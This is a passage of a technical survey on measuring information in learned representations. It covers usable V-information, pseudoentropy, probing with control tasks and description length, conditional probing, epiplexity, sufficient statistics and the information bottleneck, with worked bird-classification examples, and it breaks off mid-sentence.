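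Xu and colleagues tested the measure on 20-frame videos of two moving handwritten digits. In one version the motion was deterministic, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, which therefore couldn't be used to order them. The reader was a PixelCNN++, a network that predicts images pixel by pixel. The usable information between frames tended to fall as they grew further apart, which let Xu and colleagues recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. Beyond that the values were irregular, which they attribute to overfitting.

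### Computational entropy in cryptography

Cryptographers had defined information relative to a limited observer decades earlier. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013) traces the idea to Yao in 1982 and to Håstad and colleagues in 1999. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) explains that Yao's version defines the entropy of a source as the length to which its messages can be compressed when both compression and decompression must be efficient.

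Håstad and colleagues define a source as having pseudoentropy of at least $k$ bits if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source whose real entropy is at least $k$ bits. Pseudoentropy can be much higher than real entropy. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random to any efficient test. If the seed is 256 bits and the output is a million bits, the output's real entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines it, but its pseudoentropy is a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction. The lowest log loss that any polynomial-time predictor can achieve on such a string is almost as high as on a truly random one.

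Usable information applies the same idea to a different purpose. A cryptographer needs a guarantee against every efficient adversary, and such guarantees rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) notes that pseudoentropy is useful only as a lower bound, because every source also looks like some source with very little entropy. Xu and colleagues instead let the family be as small as one likes, and for a linear layer, one can fit the layer and measure its loss.

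### Estimation from data

Ethayarajh and colleagues give a recipe that needs two fitted models:

1. Fit a rule $g'$ from the family to predict the target from the concepts, by minimising log loss on training data.
2. Fit a rule $g$ from the same family to the same targets, with every input replaced by a blank.
3. Compute the average log loss of each rule on held-out examples.
4. Subtract the loss of $g'$ from the loss of $g$.

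For a classifier with a constant term, the blank-input rule only needs to match the class frequencies. With 200 equally common bird species, the rule's loss is about 7.6 bits, so a label predictor with a held-out loss of 2.1 bits would have extracted about 5.5 bits from the concepts.

The definition uses the best rule in the family, but training may not find it. A worse rule has a higher expected loss, so imperfect training mostly makes the estimate of usable information too low. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that training has reached the optimum for large language models, and that they assume it has. Sampling error can push the estimate in either direction. Zhang and colleagues, who use the measure to test datasets for flaws, treat estimates below 0.01 bits as zero because an estimate can be slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero.

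Overfitting lowers the estimate of usable information before it noticeably lowers accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. After ten passes through the training data, test accuracy was only slightly below its peak, but the estimates for all four models were at their lowest. The models had begun assigning less probability to the correct answers well before their predictions became wrong. To check that they had enough data, Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained BERT, a widely used language model, on growing fractions of the training set. The estimate stopped rising at about 80% of the data. If it had still been rising at 100%, that would have suggested that the reader could extract more than the estimate showed.

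Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error. Let $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the usable information that one gets by fitting the best rules to $n$ samples and measuring their loss on the same samples. If the logarithm of every forecast probability lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

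Here $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log probabilities, which measures how well they can match random plus and minus signs attached to $n$ samples. A family that can fit noise has high complexity. For many common families, the complexity shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the other term does.

The bound can still be large. Suppose a reader of the 11,788 bird photographs never gives a species a probability below 1 in 1,000, so that $B$ is about 6.9 nats. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about half a bit, and reducing it to a twentieth of a bit would take a hundred times as many photographs. Without a cap on its weights, the logistic reader of the plain code doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because its forecasts approach 0 and 1.

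The bound is not useful for an overly flexible family. With the lookup table from the "black wings" logit to species, $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the full 7.6 bits, but the table can match any pattern of signs, so its complexity does not shrink as samples accumulate. Held-out data, which the recipe uses and the theorem does not, would immediately show that the table does not generalize.

This result differs from McAllester and Stratos's limit on certifying mutual information because an estimate of usable information only has to cover the patterns that one family can express, while a certificate for mutual information has to allow for patterns that only an unlimited reader could find. Xu and colleagues also found a practical advantage when they tried to recover which of 7 to 20 simulated variables depended directly on one another. In one simulation, they needed only about 100 samples with a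 simple Gaussian reader, even though the reader's assumptions did not match how they had generated the data. Estimators of mutual information, including CPC and MINE, made more errors at all sample sizes.

### Usable information for a single example

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a score for a single example. With $g$ and $g'$ as in the recipe, the pointwise V-information of an example with concepts $c$ and target $y$ is

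$$\text{PVI}(c \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[c](y).$$

The score for an example is the number of bits by which the concepts reduce the reader's log loss on it, and the average score over the distribution is the usable information. If crows have a base rate of 1 in 200 and the reader gives "crow" a probability of one half after seeing a crow's concepts, the log loss falls from 7.6 bits to 1, so the score is $7.6 - 1 = 6.6$ bits.

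The score for a single example can be negative, although the average cannot. Training chooses $g'$ to do well on average, and a rule that helps with most birds can mislead the reader about an unusual one. If a crow has white wings and the reader lowers the probability of "crow" to 1 in 1,000, the score is about −2.3 bits. The score can also be negative when the reader answers correctly. If the correct class has a base rate of 90% and the reader gives it a probability of 60%, the reader still chooses that class, but the score is −0.58 bits.

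Strongly negative scores often indicate labelling errors. One SNLI example pairs a description of a woman laughing with the sentence "The woman is not laughing", with a label meaning that the second follows from the first. BERT's score for this example was −7.9 bits. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed" is labelled ungrammatical and has a score of −3.5 bits. Other low-scoring examples were correctly labelled but hard, so a person still has to check the labels.

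These scores depend on the reader more for some datasets than for others. Scores from different language models had correlations above 0.8 on SNLI, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, which contains less usable information for these models. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that the average score over a subset of examples is not the usable information of that subset, because the rules were optimal for the whole distribution. For example, retraining the models on a single class would give zero usable information, because the target would never vary.

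### The choice of reader

Usable information is a fact about the data once someone has chosen the family $\mathcal{V}$, but an obvious objection is that nothing in the theory determines that choice. Gallistel and King (2011) raised a related worry about a measure that calculates the reduction in uncertainty from an observer's beliefs alone, writing that "the subjectivity that it implies is deeply unsettling". *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) shows what goes wrong with that measure. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but an observer believes they match two times out of three. By the observer's beliefs, one coin provides 0.08 bits about the other. The usable information is zero, because it averages the loss over the coins' actual outcomes.

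The choice of family still matters a great deal. In a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Ethayarajh and colleagues found 0.724 bits of usable information for BERT, and 0.490 bits when they kept only 50 potentially offensive words. For DistilGPT2, a smaller language model, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 bits in the full tweets and 0.563 bits in a set of offensive words. The words therefore account for about 68% of the usable information for BERT and 87% for DistilGPT2, though differences in the word lists or training may explain part of the gap.

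An estimate of nearly zero usable information is especially likely to change when a different kind of model is used. Xu and colleagues examined methods that try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, from a representation by training it until a particular kind of model can no longer predict the attribute. The methods worked against that kind of model but often failed against others. In one case, a small neural network could still predict the attribute with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

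Xu and colleagues reply that their measure makes its assumptions explicit, which they call "a feature instead of a bug". Mutual information also rests on an assumption about the reader, that it can use any rule, and no actual reader can. An accuracy or an $R^2$ also depends on which model someone fitted. Usable information is therefore no more subjective than these alternatives, though the assumptions it makes explicit can still be bad. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear label predictor, the choice of predictive family is largely settled because the linear layer is the reader. If there is no particular reader, results for several families are more informative than a result for one, and anyone who claims that the concepts are unusable should name the families that failed. When the readers are people, nobody can write down the family.

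Even with the right family, usable information describes the best rule in the family, not the rule that a reader actually follows. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each have 1 bit of usable information. The family contains the correct rule, but only one system uses it, so that system is always right while the other is wrong half the time. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) explains, for communication systems, that the remedy depends on where the loss occurs. If the information is missing from the message, the message must be improved. If no rule in the family can extract it, a richer family is needed, and if the reader follows a bad rule, better training is needed.

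Finding the best rule also takes data, and usable information doesn't account for how much. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore propose a measure that depends on the number of examples the reader has learned from. Under certain technical conditions, it converges to usable information as the number of examples grows. With few examples, it can be negative. In their tests on identifying parts of speech and grammatical relations, a reader trained on little data overfitted to BERT's high-dimensional representations and did worse than if it had ignored them. A label predictor trained on a few hundred x-rays could overfit to a long list of concepts in the same way.

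## Probing: measuring how hard information is to extract

Usable information measures how well the best rule in a family predicts a property, but not how many examples a reader needs to find that rule or how complicated the rule is. Both matter when researchers study representations with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a representation. The researcher runs labelled inputs through a trained network, keeps its weights fixed, and trains the probe on the internal features. For instance, one could test whether an image network represents wing colour by training a probe to predict "black wings" from its features.

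Most of the methods come from research on language models, where a common test property is a word's part of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so predicting the label sometimes takes context.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe is itself trained. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether an accurate probe has found linguistic structure in the representation or has just learned the task from its training labels. If the representation preserves the whole sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough labels can learn any task from it.

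### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's solution is to give the same probe a second, control task with random labels. They probed ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word at each of its layers, on about 40,000 training sentences with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, matching the real tag frequencies. If "cat" drew "preposition", every "cat" in the training and test data counted as a preposition. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

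| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 97.3% on real grammar and the linear probe scores 97.2%, but the larger probe is far better at memorising random labels, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help. With two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

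Selectivity alone isn't enough to choose a probe, though. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 and an accuracy of 89.0%. A probe with one hidden layer had an accuracy of 92.3% but a selectivity of −0.7, so it did slightly better on the control task than on real grammar. Choosing the bilinear probe for its higher selectivity would miss some information about syntax that a bilinear function may be unable to extract.

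Control tasks also change comparisons between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer, which is closer to the input, makes words easier to identify. Since most words nearly always have the same part of speech, a probe can use a word's identity as a shortcut, so the first layer's higher accuracy may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

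The same shortcut exists in the cleaned CUB data, where all birds of a species share their attribute labels. A probe that recognises the species could predict "black wings" without using any information about wing colour. A suitable control task would assign each of the 200 species a random yes-or-no label. If the probe predicted these labels equally well, its accuracy on "black wings" would be poor evidence that the features represent wing colour.

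*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy, but a control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main experiments beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so the real probes had extracted more than position.

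A weakness of the original design is that the representation helps with the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its part-of-speech accuracy. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although it had been the most selective in other tests. The paper questions the assumption that representations contain no information about random labels. A vector for "cat" usually identifies the word, and the random tag depends only on the word. Accuracy on the control task therefore partly measures how easy it is to identify the word.

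### An embedding contains no more than its sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between extracting structure and learning the task. If the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property, the best probe is the one with the lowest log loss, because it gives the tightest bound. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language includes memorising words. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters.

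But on this view, nobody needs a probe to compare the information in an embedding with that in its sentence. BERT's vectors consist of real numbers, so different sentences will almost certainly get different vectors, and the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. By the invariance of mutual information, the vectors then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about language rather than about BERT.

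Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors must be at least as informative, because they identify both the word and its context. For each estimate of this information, they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the best validation loss. The estimate was still slightly lower for BERT than for fastText in six of eleven languages, with a difference of 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. So even probes chosen only for performance partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

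Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing should measure how easily information can be extracted, but that researchers had not yet defined ease of extraction rigorously. They name Xu and colleagues' usable information as a possible exception. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the proof but conclude that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. They argue that BERT does useful work without adding information, just as decrypting a message does.

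### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction as the length of a message. Suppose Alice has a set of representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, each label takes as many bits as the probe's log loss on it. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to get it to him. The description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe.

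The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, random starting weights, and training procedure, then divide the labels into blocks. For example, suppose 80 photographs show four equally common species, and the blocks end at labels 10, 20, 40 and 80. One representation encodes the species plainly, and the other scrambles it.

1. Nobody has a trained probe yet, so Alice sends the first 10 labels at $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits each.
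2. Alice and Bob separately train the agreed probe on those 10 labels. Because they follow the same procedure, they get identical probes, and Alice uses hers to encode labels 11 to 20.
3. Both retrain on all 20 labels, and Alice encodes labels 21 to 40.
4. Both retrain on 40 labels, and Alice encodes the last 40.

| Labels sent | Plain: bits per label | Plain: total bits | Scrambled: bits per label | Scrambled: total bits |
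|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 21–40 | 0.3 | 6 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 41–80 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 20 |
| All 80 | | 38 | | 86 |

Sending every label at 2 bits would take 160 bits. Suppose that after training on all 80 labels, both probes have a loss of 0.1 bits per label. Testing the final probes would show no difference between the representations, but the message for the scrambled one is more than twice as long. If Bob had the final probe from the start, the labels would take only $80 \times 0.1 = 8$ bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remainder, 30 bits for the plain representation and 78 for the scrambled one, as the number of bits needed to describe the model.

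In general, with $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the online code length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i|z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the representation of example $i$ and $\theta_j$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_j$ labels.

The variational code sends the probe explicitly. Sending every weight to many decimal places would be wasteful, since small changes to most weights barely affect the predictions. Alice and Bob therefore agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training finds a distribution $\beta$ instead of a single value for each weight. The code length is

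$$L_{\text{var}} = D(\beta\|\alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\ell_i(\theta)\right],$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the log loss on label $i$ of a probe with weights $\theta$. The divergence is the cost of the probe, and the rest is the cost of the labels. A weight that can vary widely without harm costs little. Training minimises the whole sum, and with a suitable prior it also removes units that are not worth their cost.

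Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Accuracy was nearly the same for ELMo's contextual layers, at 97.5% for the first and 97.3% for the second, and which layer scored higher could change with the random seed. The online code took 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second, and the order of the code lengths was the same for all five seeds.

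On ELMo's word layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the control task of random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the online code was longer for the control task (302 kilobits, compared with 173). With the variational code, training reduced the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real task, compared with 214 and 137 for the control task. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while the code was always shorter for the real task.

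The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on growing subsets of the data. The two codes gave similar results on ELMo, but Voita and Titov note that in earlier work on images, variational codes compressed much worse than online codes. The two codes may therefore give different results on photographs of birds.

### Surplus description length

When two representations are compared by description length, the better one can change as the dataset grows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, illustrate this with a yes-or-no label for whether an unknown subset of the digits in a long binary string contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a copy of the label with some random errors, and the other is the string itself. A probe can use the noisy copy immediately, but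 the errors limit its accuracy however many examples it sees. The string is useless at first, but a probe that can solve linear equations will predict every label perfectly once it has seen slightly more examples than there are digits. Description length is therefore shorter with the noisy copy on a small dataset and with the string on a large one.

The same reversal happened with ELMo. With 461 labels, the word layer had the shortest code, 12% shorter than the first contextual layer's. With 474,838 labels, the word layer's code was 76% longer than the first contextual layer's.

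Whitney and colleagues' alternative starts from a target loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples, the surplus description length is

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\left(0,\; L(i)-\varepsilon\right).$$

The surplus includes only loss above the target. In the 80-bird example, with a target of 0.2 bits, each of the first ten labels in the plain representation contributes $2.0 - 0.2 = 1.8$ bits, and the next two blocks contribute 6 and 2 bits in total. The last block is below the target, so it contributes nothing. The surplus is 26 bits for the plain representation and 70 for the scrambled one. Another 80 labels at 0.1 bits each would add 8 bits to both online codes without changing either surplus.

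Whitney and colleagues found that, for ELMo with a target of 0.1 nats, the second contextual layer had about 2.6 times the surplus description length of the first. The first contextual layer needed about 238,000 labels to reach the target, and the second needed about 475,000. The word layer had not reached it by the end of the dataset, so its results are only lower bounds. With 461 labels, no layer had reached the target, but a comparison of description lengths would still have ranked one layer best.

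For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as the target. If the concepts omit information needed to reach that loss, their surplus description length is infinite, however good the probe. In practice, a finite dataset then gives only a lower bound, which doesn't show whether the target is impossible or just needs more data. Both surplus description length and description length depend on the probe's architecture and training procedure. Description length was stable across Voita and Titov's ten settings, but these were all networks with one or two hidden layers.

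### What a representation adds to a baseline

Researchers often compare a representation with a simpler baseline by subtracting the baseline's probe performance from the representation's. This can mislead when the two contain different information. In the toy world of crow, raven, cardinal and blue jay, suppose the baseline is "black wings" and the representation is "wedge-shaped tail", which is true only of the raven. The wings provide 1 bit about the species and the tail provides 0.81, so the tail scores −0.19 bits. But someone who already knows the wing colour still learns something from the tail, because it separates the raven from the crow.

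Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, gives the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline $B$ together with the representation $Z$, and the other receives $B$ together with a row of zeros. The difference in their log losses estimates the conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y|B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B,Z).$$

In the example, one bit of uncertainty remains once the wing colour is known. The tail removes all of it for black-winged birds and none for the others, so it adds 0.5 bits. The quantity is never negative if the family lets the reader ignore any part of its input. A network whose first layer mixes the inputs with fixed random weights may not meet this condition.

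As with ordinary usable information, the result depends on the reader. If the baseline is $N$ and the representation is $Y \text{ XOR } N$, the conditional mutual information is 1 bit, but a logistic reader can extract none of it.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to study RoBERTa, a language model with a word layer and twelve contextual layers. Ordinary subtraction suggested that the deeper layers lose information about parts of speech, because the advantage over the word layer fell from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.175 bits at layer 12. When both probes received the word layer as a baseline, the decline was only from 0.226 to 0.219 bits. The deeper layers had kept almost all the information that comes from context and had mainly made the information in the word itself harder to extract. ELMo showed a similar but weaker pattern, which supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the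 difference between its layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word layer did not change the trends.

The same method applies to concepts. If the baseline is a list of concepts and the representation is an image network's features, the conditional usable information is what the features add for a reader who already has the concepts.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) extend conditional usable information to comparisons between two networks. They call two representations functionally similar for a target if neither adds usable information to the other. They connect this to stitching, in which a small trained map feeds one network's representation into the final layers of another. If the final layers stay fixed, the conditional usable information that the replaced representation would add equals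 the increase in log loss from stitching, or zero if the loss falls. The comparison has to run in both directions, because a detailed representation may replace a coarse one without raising the loss even when the reverse replacement raises it.

### Epiplexity

A long description can mean that the labels follow a complicated rule or that they are unpredictable. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, separates these two cases. Consider every program $P$ that can compute label probabilities from the inputs within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimises

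$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(Y|X)\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and $X$ and $Y$ stand for the inputs and labels of a whole dataset. The length of the chosen program is the conditional epiplexity, and its expected log loss is the conditional time-bounded entropy. The first is the structure that an observer with that much computing time can learn, and the second is what remains unpredictable to it.

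Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity simply as the area under a network's loss curve above its final loss. For the 80 birds, this gives 30 bits for the plain representation and 78 for the scrambled one, the same as the model part of Voita and Titov's codelength. The new theory gives a more general meaning to a quantity that probing researchers could already calculate. Finzi and colleagues describe the argument for this estimate as heuristic, and they also give a more rigorous method. In that method, a student network learns from data generated by a teacher network, and the estimate is the accumulated divergence between their predictions. The simple estimate is usually higher, but the two correlate well across their datasets.

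Finzi and colleagues replace the choice of a probe in description-length probing with a limit on computation. For each compute budget, they search over model sizes and amounts of training data for the shortest total description. The result then depends less on one arbitrary architecture, although someone still has to choose the budget and the kinds of network to search.

A representation is easy to read only if both the model's description length and the remaining loss are low. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, which is almost as hard to predict as true randomness, has almost no epiplexity, because an efficient observer finds nothing in it to learn. Similarly, a logistic reader learns nothing from the scrambled two-bit code. The reader's loss starts at 1 bit and never falls, so the area above the final loss is zero.

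Epiplexity typically grows with the dataset, because a model can learn finer patterns from more data, so it does not replace surplus description length. Finzi and colleagues also designed it for choosing training data, where more learnable structure is an advantage. But if two sets of concepts predict the species equally well, the one that requires less learning is better.

### Extractable information and information the model uses

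None of these measures shows that a network uses the information a probe extracts. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word layer with random ones, and a probe could still predict parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model's first contextual layer. The code was longer, at 294 kilobits instead of 192, but still much shorter than the 462 kilobits for the word layer alone. The random layers had not been trained to use parts of speech. The information was there because the layers mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours.

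Suppose a concept bottleneck model has a linear label predictor whose weight on "black wings" is zero for every species. A probe could read the wing colour perfectly from the concept scores, with a very short code, but intervening on the "black wings" score would show that it has no effect on the model's prediction. An ordinary network has no named score to change, so a researcher has to alter its internal features and check whether the output changes.

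## Sufficient and minimal sufficient statistics

Probes and usable information measure how well a reader can extract a property from a representation, but neither sets a standard for how much of the input a representation should keep. Fisher's *On the mathematical foundations of theoretical statistics* (1922) introduced such a standard, the sufficient statistic. A statistic is any quantity calculated from data. It is sufficient for an unknown parameter if it summarises, in Fisher's words, "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample".

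Suppose someone tosses a coin four times and records the sequence. The unknown parameter is $\theta$, the probability of heads. A sequence with $t$ heads has probability $\theta^t(1-\theta)^{4-t}$, whatever the order. If two tosses were heads, there are six possible orders, and each has probability one sixth whether $\theta$ is 0.1 or 0.9. The order is therefore no evidence about $\theta$, and the count of heads can replace the sequence. Someone who kept only the count could shuffle two heads and two tails at random, and the new sequence would be as useful for estimating $\theta$ as the original.

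*Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?* gives the Rasch model from educational testing as an example. The model assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Under this assumption, the total score is sufficient for ability, so also knowing which questions the person got right adds no information about their ability.

Both examples depend on their assumptions. If each toss could depend on the previous one, the sequences HHTT and HTHT would no longer be equally likely, and the count would omit evidence about the coin's tendency to repeat its last result.

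### Factorisation and minimal sufficiency

The Fisher–Neyman factorisation criterion makes sufficiency easy to check. A statistic $t(x)$ is sufficient for $\theta$ exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

$$p(x|\theta) = u(t(x),\theta)\,v(x),$$

where $u$ depends on the data only through the statistic and $v$ does not involve $\theta$. For the coin, $u$ is $\theta^t(1-\theta)^{4-t}$ and $v$ is 1.

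The full sequence also passes this test, since nothing is lost by keeping everything. In 1950, Lehmann and Scheffé therefore defined a minimal sufficient statistic as a sufficient statistic that one can compute from every other sufficient statistic. One finds it by comparing samples. If the ratio of two samples' probabilities does not depend on $\theta$, they provide the same evidence about it, and a minimal sufficient statistic gives them the same value. For sequences with $t_1$ and $t_2$ heads, the ratio is

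$$\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{t_1-t_2},$$

which is constant only if $t_1 = t_2$. The count therefore merges as many sequences as it can without losing evidence.

The following table compares four summaries of the four tosses, on the assumption that every value of $\theta$ was equally likely beforehand.

| Summary | Possible values | Bits about the sequence | Bits about $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
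| Full sequence | 16 | 3.64 | 0.75 |
| Heads in each half | 9 | 2.97 | 0.75 |
| Total heads | 5 | 2.32 | 0.75 |
| Whether any toss was heads | 2 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The first three are sufficient, and the total is minimal.

### Sufficiency for prediction

For a concept representation, the photograph takes the place of the sequence and the target takes the place of $\theta$. The concepts $C$ are sufficient for the target $Y$ when

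$$I(Y;X|C) = 0,$$

so that someone who knows the concepts learns nothing more about the target from the photograph. (Completeness scores, which measure how well a concept set reproduces a model's predictions or the task label, turn this yes-or-no condition into a matter of degree.) If an encoder computes the concepts from the photograph, the condition is equivalent to $I(C;Y) = I(X;Y)$, the form that Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, use. Human labels can contain information that the photograph lacks, so for them the conditional form is the safer one.

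The concepts are minimal sufficient if they have the lowest $I(X;C)$ of all sufficient representations. Such a representation groups two photographs together exactly when they imply the same probabilities for the target. In the toy world of crow, raven, cardinal and blue jay, the species name is minimal sufficient for the species. The species name together with "snowy background" is still sufficient but not minimal, because it keeps a detail of the photograph that isn't needed to predict the species.

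This example shows a limit of the standard. Whenever the photograph determines the target, the target is a minimal sufficient representation. A model whose only concept was "species" would therefore meet the standard perfectly but give a birdwatcher no other concepts to check.

### The information bottleneck

The count of heads is still a single number after a million tosses, but such short sufficient statistics are rare. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei explain that a sufficient statistic almost always has to grow with the data unless the distribution belongs to the exponential family, which includes coin tosses and the bell curve. For example, the minimal sufficient statistic for the centre of a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with very heavy tails, is the whole sorted list of measurements. A minimal sufficient statistic usually exists but is hardly shorter than the data, so *To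 Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, is imprecise in stating that most distributions have no exact one.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, allow a representation to lose some relevant information in exchange for a shorter description. They were dissatisfied with the standard theory of lossy compression, which requires someone to specify in advance how bad each kind of error is. For speech, nobody knows which features of the sound wave matter to a listener. But if the purpose is to recover the words, a transcript can define what is relevant, and the goal is a code that keeps information about the transcript and discards the rest of the sound.

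The method chooses the probabilities $p(c|x)$ with which an encoder assigns each input to a code, so as to minimise

$$I(C;X) - \beta\, I(C;Y).$$

The first term penalizes detail about the input, and $\beta$ sets the weight on information about the target. At $\beta = 0$, every input gets the same code. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, no loss of relevant information is acceptable, and the problem becomes finding a minimal sufficient statistic.

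Suppose knee x-rays come in four equally common types, for which the probability of needing surgery is 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. The target is whether the patient needs surgery. One could report the type, only whether the risk is low or high, or nothing.

| Report | $I(C;X)$ | $I(C;Y)$ | Best of the three when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | $\beta$ is below 1.4 |
| Low or high risk | 1 | 0.71 | $\beta$ is between 1.4 and 19 |
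| Exact type | 2 | 0.77 | $\beta$ is above 19 |

Only the exact type is sufficient. But it uses one more bit than "low or high risk" and adds just 0.05 bits of information about the target, so the method selects it only when $\beta$ is very high.

Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei point out that an empty code is always optimal for $\beta \le 1$. By the data processing inequality, a code's information about the target cannot exceed its information about the input, so no code can score below zero, which is the empty code's score. When the input determines the target, as in the toy bird world, the trade-off disappears. "Black wings" scores $1-\beta$ and the species name scores $2-2\beta$, so the species name is optimal for any $\beta$ above 1 and the empty code is optimal for any $\beta$ below 1.

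Tishby and colleagues derive the form of the best encoder:

$$p(c|x) = \frac{p(c)}{Z(x,\beta)}\exp\left(-\beta\, D\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|c)\big)\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An input is likely to receive a code if the code implies similar probabilities for the target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the similarity, and it follows from the objective without anyone having to choose it. The formula isn't a direct recipe, because $p(y|c)$ depends on the encoder that one is trying to find. Tishby and colleagues therefore start from a guess and update the distributions in turn until they settle.

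This calculation requires the true joint distribution of inputs and targets. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei report that, with a finite sample, the error in estimating mutual information grows with the number of values the code can take. A moderate $\beta$, which keeps the code short, can then give better results than trying for full sufficiency.

### Recoding a minimal sufficient statistic

Neither minimal sufficiency nor the bottleneck makes a representation readable. Let $g$ be an invertible function. Since $C$ and $g(C)$ determine each other,

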